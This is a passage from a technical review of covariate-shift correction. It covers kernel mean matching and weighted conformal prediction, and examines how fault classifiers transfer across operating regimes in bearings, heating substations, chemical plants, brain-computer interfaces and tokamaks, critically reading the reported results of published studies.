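| Moderate | 87 | 72 | 0.079 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Strong | 22 | 27 | 0.163 | 0.065 | 0.046 |
| Severe | 10 | 26 | 0.240 | 0.101 | 0.126 |

Under the severe shift, KMM had the larger effective sample size and the larger error. The true ratio reached about 4,700 in the population, so weights of at most 10 could not reproduce the target. Raising the cap from 5 to 100 reduced the bias from 0.153 to 0.047, but it also reduced the effective sample size from 52 to 4. A user should therefore check both the remaining mismatch and the effective sample size.

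Dependence between readings also affects cross-validation. If random folds put one second's reading in the training data and the next second's in the held-out data, the held-out loss will be too low. Keeping whole runs or time blocks in one fold avoids most of this bias. Serov and colleagues note that such splitting doesn't correct covariate shift, so the held-out losses still need weights.

### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

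Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty about each target input by giving it a set of possible labels, whereas an error estimate is an average over all target inputs. For a fault classifier, a set that should contain the right label with 90% probability might contain "healthy", "faulty" or both.

The common split version of conformal prediction sets aside some labelled source examples for calibration. For each one, the user computes a score s(x, y) that is high when the true label y fits the classifier's output poorly, such as 1 minus the predicted probability of y. With 99 calibration examples and a coverage goal of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

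If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This coverage holds even for a poor classifier, but the prediction sets are larger.

This argument fails under covariate shift. Suppose the true label's score is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 at low load and between 0 and 1 at high load. If 80% of the calibration examples are at low load, a threshold of 0.5 covers 90% of the source. In a target with only 30% of examples at low load, the same threshold covers 65%. Weighting the calibration examples by the density ratio raises the threshold to 0.86, which restores 90% coverage.

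Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that a weighted threshold restores the guarantee exactly if the user knows the true weights, a result that *KMM-CP* restates. The new input x also counts in the ranking, so calibration example i receives the share

$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_l w(x_l)+w(x)}$$

and the new input receives the rest, placed at an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares add up to 90%. If the calibration weights sum to 100 and the new input has a weight of 20, its own share is 17%. The calibration examples can then never reach 90%, so the set contains every label. That is uninformative but safe for an input that the source hardly covers.

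### KMM-CP and its selective version

*KMM-CP* takes the calibration weights from kernel mean matching (KMM). KMM provides no weight for the new input, so the method divides each calibration weight by their sum and uses one threshold for all target inputs. As a result, the method loses the exact guarantee, and its prediction sets no longer widen automatically for rare inputs.

An approximate guarantee takes their place. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration labels, the difference between the actual and the promised coverage is at most

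$$L\times\mathrm{MMD}+2\varepsilon+\frac{5+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The MMD is the distance between the weighted calibration inputs and the true target distribution. For each threshold, a kernel-space function approximates the probability, given x, that the score falls below it. L limits the norm of these functions, and ε is the largest approximation error. The last term accounts for the randomness of the labels and depends on the effective sample size of the weights.

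The bound follows from splitting the coverage error into two parts. The first comes from averaging the score probabilities over slightly wrong inputs, and it would be the only error if the user knew those probabilities at every input. The first two terms of the bound limit this part. The second arises because the calibration sample gives only one observed score per input, and a few heavily weighted scores can move the threshold a long way.

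With an effective sample size of 1,000 and δ = 5%, the last term alone is 20 percentage points. The calibration sets in the experiments had between 305 and 6,169 molecules, so the bound could not certify useful coverage there. It was more useful for comparing the methods. Ranking them by the sum of the measured mismatch and 1/√n_eff gave nearly the same order as ranking them by observed coverage error.

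When the source doesn't cover the whole target, the selective version makes no prediction for some target inputs. Like double-weighting, it gives each target input a weight αⱼ between 0 and 1 and finds these weights jointly with the calibration weights. The αⱼ must average at least 0.5. For fixed calibration weights, an input gets a weight of 0 if including it would worsen the match by more than a common threshold, and a weight of 1 if it would worsen it by less. Only inputs exactly at the threshold can get an intermediate weight. The method then drops every input with αⱼ below 0.2 and runs ordinary KMM again on the rest.

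The selection uses no labels, so covariate shift still holds among the inputs that remain. The coverage claim applies only to those inputs. This is acceptable when someone can handle the rest, such as a clinician who reviews the cases on which the classifier abstains.

The table shows the gap between promised and actual coverage for each dataset in the molecular experiments. The earlier comparison of weighting methods gave only the averages from these experiments. The datasets had between 2,033 and 41,132 molecules, and all used the same cap and the same minimum average of αⱼ.

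| Dataset | Unweighted | Two densities, 8 dimensions | Classifier | KMM | Selective KMM | Molecules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.166 | 0.093 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 71% |
| Toxicity | 0.409 | 0.103 | 0.073 | 0.053 | 0.015 | 58% |
| Entry into the brain | 0.424 | 0.329 | 0.396 | 0.319 | 0.213 | 60% |
| Effect on a heart channel | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 77% |
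| Activity against HIV | 0.185 | 0.145 | 0.297 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 62% |
| Average | 0.244 | 0.140 | 0.178 | 0.113 | 0.063 | 66% |

*KMM-CP* claims in its abstract to reduce the coverage gap by over 50% compared with existing approaches. This figure is based on a 55% drop, from 0.140 with density-based weights on all the molecules to 0.063 with selective KMM on about two thirds of them. Ordinary KMM, which covers every molecule, reduced the gap by 19%. The experiments did not apply the competing weights to the retained molecules, so the benefit of KMM's weights is hard to separate from the benefit of leaving out difficult molecules.

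The gap also doesn't show whether coverage is too high or too low. On the HIV data, the classifier's weights gave a coverage of 99.7% at every promised level from 50% to 90%. The resulting prediction sets are too large to be useful, but they rarely miss the right label. Without weights, sets with a promised coverage of 90% contained the right label only 68% of the time. KMM raised this to 79% and selective KMM to 88%.

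For entry into the brain, no method came close to the nominal 90% coverage. Coverage was 44% without weights, 72% with KMM and 69% with selective KMM. A user could not have detected the shortfall from the target inputs alone.

Average coverage can also hide poor results for a rare class. If 5% of machines are faulty, prediction sets that always contain only "healthy" have 95% coverage and miss every fault. A class-conditional version of *KMM-CP* computes the threshold from the calibration examples of one chosen class, with weights rescaled to sum to 1 within that class. The experiments used the active class for activity data and the non-toxic class for toxicity data. The average gap was 0.24 without weights, 0.15 with weights from two densities in eight dimensions, 0.12 with KMM and 0.08 with selective KMM. For a fault classifier, calibrating on faults would address the more serious mistake,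 but it needs enough labelled faults in the source, and the weights reduce their effective number further.

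## Moving classifiers between operating regimes

Engineers can often label faults in one operating regime, such as a test bench at a fixed speed, while the machines they care about run in another. Unlabelled data from the second regime are usually easy to collect, and covariate-shift methods can use them. But these methods assume that p(y|x) stays the same when p(x) changes, and a new speed or load can violate this assumption by changing what a healthy signal looks like.

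### One bearing at three speeds

Suppose a company wants to detect damaged bearings in its ventilation fans. Its engineers record the vibration of bearings with known defects on a test bench, mostly at 600 revolutions per minute (rpm). In service, the fans run mostly at 1,000 rpm, and nobody knows the condition of their bearings.

The choice of inputs comes before any weighting. A roller causes a small impact each time it passes over a defect, and the impacts repeat at a rate proportional to the shaft speed. For a simple bearing with N rollers of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, the rate is

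$$f=\frac N2\left(1\mp\frac dD\right)f_{\text{shaft}}$$

with a minus sign for a defect on the outer ring and a plus sign for one on the inner ring. The table uses the approximate dimensions of two bearings from a 2023 study by Li, Yu and colleagues, *Fusion with Joint Distribution and Adversarial Networks*.

| Defect | 600 rpm | 800 rpm | 1,000 rpm | Impacts per revolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
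| Outer ring, 10 rollers | 41 Hz | 55 Hz | 68 Hz | 4.1 |
| Inner ring, 11 rollers | 65 Hz | 87 Hz | 108 Hz | 6.5 |

A peak between 65 and 68 Hz indicates an inner-ring fault at 600 rpm but an outer-ring fault at 1,000 rpm. If the inputs are raw frequencies, the change of speed is therefore partly a concept shift. Dividing every frequency by the shaft speed removes the concept shift, because the values in the last column are the same at all speeds.

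The vibration also changes in strength. The force from a slightly unbalanced rotor grows with the square of the speed, so it is 2.8 times as large at 1,000 rpm as at 600, and a level that suggests damage on the bench may be normal in service. The engineers can add speed as an input to the classifier or divide each vibration level by the level from a healthy fan at the same speed. Some differences will remain, because the fan's frame amplifies certain frequencies that don't change with speed.

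The labelled bench readings may also differ from those of a bearing that wears out gradually if the engineers machined the defects, as the suppliers of Li and colleagues' data did. The unlabelled recordings from service should cover complete runs and include a log of speed, load and maintenance, since a different lubricant or sensor mounting can also change what a reading means.

Next comes the overlap check. Suppose the engineers have 2,000 labelled recordings, and the speeds are distributed as follows:

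| | 600 rpm | 800 rpm | 1,000 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Service | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Weight | 0.14 | 1.2 | 12 |

The 100 bench recordings at 1,000 rpm carry 60% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 260. If the engineers collect and label another 200 bench recordings at 1,000 rpm, the effective sample size rises to about 720. No weighting method could achieve that with the original data. Good overlap in speed doesn't show that a reading means the same thing on the bench and in service.

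Engineers can use weighting if only the mix of speeds and loads differs, or alignment if the change affects healthy and faulty readings in the same way. If the new regime changes the signature of some faults but not others, they need labels from that regime.

Weighted cross-validation that keeps whole runs together can then compare candidate settings, and the comparison should include the unadapted classifier. The final check needs target labels, which the company can get by inspecting bearings when it replaces them. Healthy and damaged bearings need separate counts. If 1% of bearings are damaged, a random sample of 300 contains only about three damaged ones. Even if the classifier catches 30 out of 30 damaged bearings, the true miss rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

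### A transfer procedure in district heating

Chavan, Réhault and Rist (2023), in *Transfer learning methodology for machine learning based fault detection and diagnostics*, tried a procedure of this kind on four district-heating substations in southern Germany. Their method first compares the correlation matrices of the sensor readings, R₁ for the source and R₂ for the target:

$$S_c=\frac{d(R_1)-d(R_1,R_2)}{d(R_1)}\times100\%$$

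Here d is a Euclidean distance. They initially allow a transfer if S_c is above 80%. They then compute the MMD of each sensor reading and, if performance is unsatisfactory, remove the readings that differ most.

They use S_c to measure concept shift and the MMD to measure covariate shift. But a correlation matrix of the inputs contains no labels, so S_c measures a different aspect of the change in p(x). Two substations could have a similarity of 100% and opposite fault rules. S_c is useful only if systems with similar correlations also tend to fail in similar ways, which is plausible for substations of the same design.

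Removing readings with a high MMD can also discard information that helps identify faults. In this study the procedure removed the heating power for domestic hot water, because households used hot water differently. The faults were artificial drops in the hot-water supply temperature. If heavy use can also lower that temperature, removing the power reading makes a normal drop harder to tell from a fault and turns covariate shift into concept shift.

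The transferred decision trees found 99% of the faulty readings on average, compared with 43% for trees trained on two weeks of data from each target substation. Their precision, the share of alarms that were real faults, fell from 99% to 83%. Faults made up about 1% of readings or less, a realistic imbalance. However, the models kept learning from labels that users supplied in the target, and the comparison did not include a source model without this feedback. The two sets of results also cover different periods and numbers of faults, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

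### Bearing diagnosis across speeds

Li and colleagues used a Jiangnan University dataset of recordings from bearings that were healthy or had a defect on the outer ring, the inner ring or a roller, running at 600, 800 and 1,000 rpm. They trained a network on labelled data from one speed and adapted it with unlabelled data from another. One method they tested matches layers of the network by MMD. Another trains the features against a domain classifier that also receives the network's predictions, and gives less weight to uncertain predictions. Their own method combines this adversarial training with a joint MMD across several layers. The table shows accuracy at the target speed.

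| Source to target | Unadapted | MMD | Adversarial | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 800 rpm | 95.8% | 97.0% | 94.7% | 97.8% |
| 600 to 1,000 rpm | 89.9% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| 800 to 600 rpm | 57.3% | 97.2% | 80.6% | 98.7% |
| 800 to 1,000 rpm | 96.0% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| 1,000 to 600 rpm | 78.0% | 87.1% | 84.8% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 to 800 rpm | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
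| Average | 85.6% | 95.4% | 91.9% | 96.8% |

A single transfer, from 800 to 600 rpm, accounts for about 61% of the combined method's average improvement. In three of the six transfers, the unadapted network was already about 96% accurate, so there was little left to gain. The size of the speed change doesn't predict the difficulty, since the unadapted network did better from 1,000 to 600 rpm than from 800 to 600.

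In the transfer from 600 to 800 rpm, adversarial training alone reduced accuracy by one point, a mild case of negative transfer. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the drop could be chance. It also doesn't report the class frequencies in the target data or whether target labels influenced the settings.

The design makes the task easier than in the fan example. The inner-ring defects were in a different model of bearing from the other three conditions, so a network could distinguish them partly by the bearing model instead of the fault. The source and target recordings also appear to come from the same few bearings, whereas each fan in service has its own bearing.

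*Multi-Layer Domain Adaptation Method for Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2017) matches source and target at several layers of a deep network, using a sum of five Gaussian kernels with widths fixed at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Like most such work, it assumes that the same set of faults occurs in source and target.

More recent results suggest that the choice of method matters in some conditions but not in others. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) compares nine methods. Seven had an overall accuracy between 81.5% and 83.2%, and the other two reached 88.1% and 91.8%. The top score had a margin of ±3.7 points, as large as its lead over the second-best score. In one operating condition, all nine methods were at least 99.9% accurate, so a benchmark of only such conditions would have shown no difference between them.

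The same comparison shows why accuracy isn't enough. In one group of tests the two leading methods had accuracies of 89.7% and 89.8%, but their calibration errors, which measure the gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy, were 0.107 and 0.058. The second method would be the better choice for an operator who shuts down a machine only when a fault is sufficiently probable.

### When the target contains only healthy machines

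Most machines in service are healthy, and newly installed ones nearly always are, but bench data often contain as many recordings of each fault as of healthy operation. Suppose the source data have four equally common classes, one healthy and three faulty, and all the unlabelled target recordings come from healthy machines.

If alignment makes the two feature distributions identical, a classifier with no source errors will assign each label to a quarter of the target recordings. Three quarters of the healthy machines will then trigger false alarms, and this problem will not be visible in the training results.

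Weighting fails when the target sample contains no faults. The faulty source recordings resemble nothing in that sample, so their weights are close to zero, and a classifier that never raises an alarm has almost no weighted loss. That classifier is correct for a target without faults, but the engineers wanted one that would detect future faults.

If engineers know that the new machine is healthy, they can compare its recordings with only the healthy source recordings. The difference gives a correction for the change in sensor or speed, which they can apply before using the classifier. This works if the change of regime affects healthy and faulty readings in the same way. Knowing that the machine is healthy is equivalent to having labels for the target recordings, so the adaptation is no longer fully unsupervised.

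Target data that include a few faults cause a weaker form of the same problem. *Deep imbalanced domain adaptation for transfer learning fault diagnosis of bearings* observes that most existing methods assume the same class frequencies in source and target, although different operating conditions produce different mixtures of faults. Wang, Baraldi and Zio, in *Deep Multi-adversarial Conditional Domain Adaptation Networks for Fault Diagnostics of Industrial Equipment*, write that few studies of fault diagnosis address the resulting negative transfer.

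Wang and colleagues use one domain classifier per health condition instead of a single one for all the data. Each is trained to separate source from target recordings of its own class. Target recordings have no labels, so an attention weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each recording counts for each domain classifier. If these weights favour the wrong class, the method will align the wrong classes. They report that the method outperformed other recent methods on bearings from two test rigs and on the automatic doors of high-speed trains.

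Jia, Ezhilarasu and Jennions (2023), in *Cross-condition fault diagnosis of an aircraft environmental control system*, applied TCA and joint distribution alignment (JDA) to the system that supplies conditioned air to an aircraft. JDA aligns the classes as well as the overall distributions. Both methods were significantly more accurate than traditional classifiers on unlabelled data from new operating conditions. When the target had a different mixture of classes, TCA, the simpler method, was more robust, with an average accuracy of 95.22%.

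That contrasts with SKADA-Bench, where TCA came close to last. One possible reason is that JDA, unlike TCA, needs guesses of the target labels, which get worse when the class frequencies change. The faults may also have been easy to separate in the features that TCA kept. Still, a target with a different mixture of classes is a milder test than one with no faults.

### A chemical process in two modes

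Chemical plants change their operating mode when raw materials or demand change. In *Importance-Weighted Transfer Learning for Fault Classification under Covariate Shift*, Pan, Xie and Su (2024) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard plant simulation with 52 variables, whose modes differ in the proportions of its two products. They trained on 2,400 records per condition from one mode and tested on 200 per condition from another, so the target data were balanced, unlike data from a real plant.

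Their classifier estimates the probability of each class by weighted least squares, with the weights raised to a power between 0 and 1 to soften them. On average it was more accurate than the same classifier without weights, though a support vector machine did better on some faults. A small neural network did very well on certain faults and badly on others. The weighted classifier also beat models trained on only 200 labelled records, which supports using plentiful old data when new labels are scarce.

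Pan and colleagues used target labels to choose the inputs, ranking the variables by how strongly they were related to the faults in both the training and the test data. The unweighted version used the same inputs, so comparing it with the weighted version is a fairer test than the absolute accuracy.

Their explanation of the results also conflicts with the assumption behind the weights. They first argue that the relation between process variables and output usually stays the same across modes, but later attribute the failure of ordinary classifiers partly to differences in the process dynamics and fault-related information. If those differences change p(y|x), any improvement must come from the part of the shift that affects only p(x).

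### Brain-computer interfaces between sessions

A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands. For instance, it may use scalp electrodes to detect whether a person is preparing to move the left or right hand. The signals change between sessions, so a classifier trained one day often works less well the next. *Transfer Learning in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2015) says that, strictly speaking, every trial could count as a slightly new task.

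Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, tested weighting on 14 sessions from five people. They trained a linear classifier on 280 labelled trials from an earlier session. They then used unlabelled trials from the first half of the new session to estimate the weights, and tested the classifier on the second half. This resembles real use, where the system has to adapt before the person can benefit from it.

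Each weight was the ratio of two fitted normal densities, raised to a power between 0 and 1. Importance-weighted cross-validation set the power without using target labels. The table shows the average error rate for each person, alongside the error rate for the power that performed best on the test trials.

| Person | Sessions | No weights | Power chosen without target labels | Best power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
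| 1 | 3 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 34.9% | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 26.9% | 23.7% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 18.3% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| All | 14 | 19.6% | 18.9% | 18.2% |

Weighting reduced the error in five sessions, increased it in one and made no difference in eight. Almost nine tenths of the total reduction came from person 3. The largest reduction, from 22.5% to 17.5%, occurred in one of that person's sessions, which had only 30 test trials, so it amounts to one or two fewer misclassified trials.

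The paper concludes that, for each person, weighting helped more when the estimated shift was larger. Person 3 is an exception, whose largest gain came in the session with the smallest shift. Person 4 had the largest shifts but gained nothing without target labels. A large shift in p(x) may come with a change in p(y|x), or with weights too uneven to be useful.

*Application of Covariate Shift Adaptation Techniques in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Li, Kambara and colleagues, 2010) lists several causes of changes between sessions, including fatigue, attention and electrode placement. These causes may differ in how they affect the relationship between signals and labels. Fatigue might make some familiar signals more common, which weighting the training examples can handle, but a displaced electrode picks up a different mixture of signals, so the same reading may correspond to a different movement.

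They combined weighting with bagging, which trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions. This made the results more stable on data from a public competition, and a live experiment also supported the method. Without bagging, a few heavily weighted trials can determine the boundary. *Multi-parametric Solution-path Algorithm for Instance-weighted Support Vector Machines* (2010) describes the same trade-off between bias and variance for 24 left-versus-right classification tasks, with weights from uLSIF.

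Results that use weights from fitted normal distributions or uLSIF don't test KMM. The closest field tests of KMM are the microarray studies and the environmental monitoring networks. The baselines are also old. A linear classifier was a strong choice in 2007, but these results don't show whether weighting would improve a modern network trained on many people.

Another approach is to adapt only when there is evidence of a change. Prasad and colleagues at Ulster and Salford used a test for covariate shift to trigger updates to a running classifier. On two competition datasets, this was significantly more accurate than a fixed classifier or ordinary semi-supervised learning. The method avoids unnecessary updates, but it can miss concept shift because it tests only the inputs.

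### Predicting disruptions in fusion devices

A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its heat and current, which can damage a large machine. Predictors are normally trained on past disruptions, but the operators of a new tokamak have none and can't safely cause many.

In *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) transferred a disruption predictor between two Chinese tokamaks, J-TEXT and EAST. J-TEXT has a round cross-section and a carbon wall, and its discharges last less than a second. EAST is larger, with an elongated cross-section and a metal wall, and its standard discharges last seven or eight seconds. The raw signals aren't comparable, so the method first turns 90 measurement channels on J-TEXT and 65 on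 EAST into the same 25 physical features.

The second step is CORAL, used in its original form and in a supervised version better suited to disruptions. Shen and colleagues report that the supervised version improved prediction on EAST with only a few EAST discharges. They acknowledge that the boundary between safe and dangerous conditions may differ between tokamaks. That would be concept shift, which matching covariances can't correct without labels.

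In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak*, Ai, Zheng and colleagues (2024) drop the separation between labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Their network compresses and reconstructs the signals and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is too high. It can learn from normal discharges alone, which suits target data that contain no faults. After each EAST discharge, the method retrains on the new data, giving more weight to recent discharges. These weights depend on time and are not density ratios.

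Ai and colleagues tested their disruption predictor on 350 randomly chosen EAST discharges from 2015 to 2019, in chronological order. It predicted 85.88% of disruptions, leaving 20 milliseconds for the safety system to react, and raised false alarms on 6.15% of normal discharges. They consider this performance comparable to that of models trained on plentiful EAST data. The result relies on target labels, but these are easy to obtain because the outcome of a discharge is often clear as soon as it ends.

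The predictor also affects the data it is later trained on. When it correctly predicts a disruption, the safety system intervenes, and the method treats the discharge as having no usable warning signals for training. Only missed disruptions supply the complete sequence, so all the labelled warning signals come from them. This selection depends on the outcome as well as the inputs.

New tokamaks also start at low power and only later move to high-performance operation. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier "scenario adaptive" study in which a model was trained on low-performance data from the target device and high-performance data from existing ones, then used to predict high-performance disruptions on the target. According to Ai and colleagues, models trained on such a mixture outperformed models trained without data from other devices. The mixture contains no high-performance data from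 the target device, so success depends on the effects of device and performance level combining in a simple way.

The most recent approach is meant to work without any disruption data from the target device. *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation* (2026) adds simulated measurements to the training data and aligns them with real ones. Simulation can supply the disruption examples missing from a target that has only healthy data. The assumption about p(y|x) then becomes an assumption about the simulator, which has to reproduce the warning signs of a disruption on a machine that may not yet have had one.
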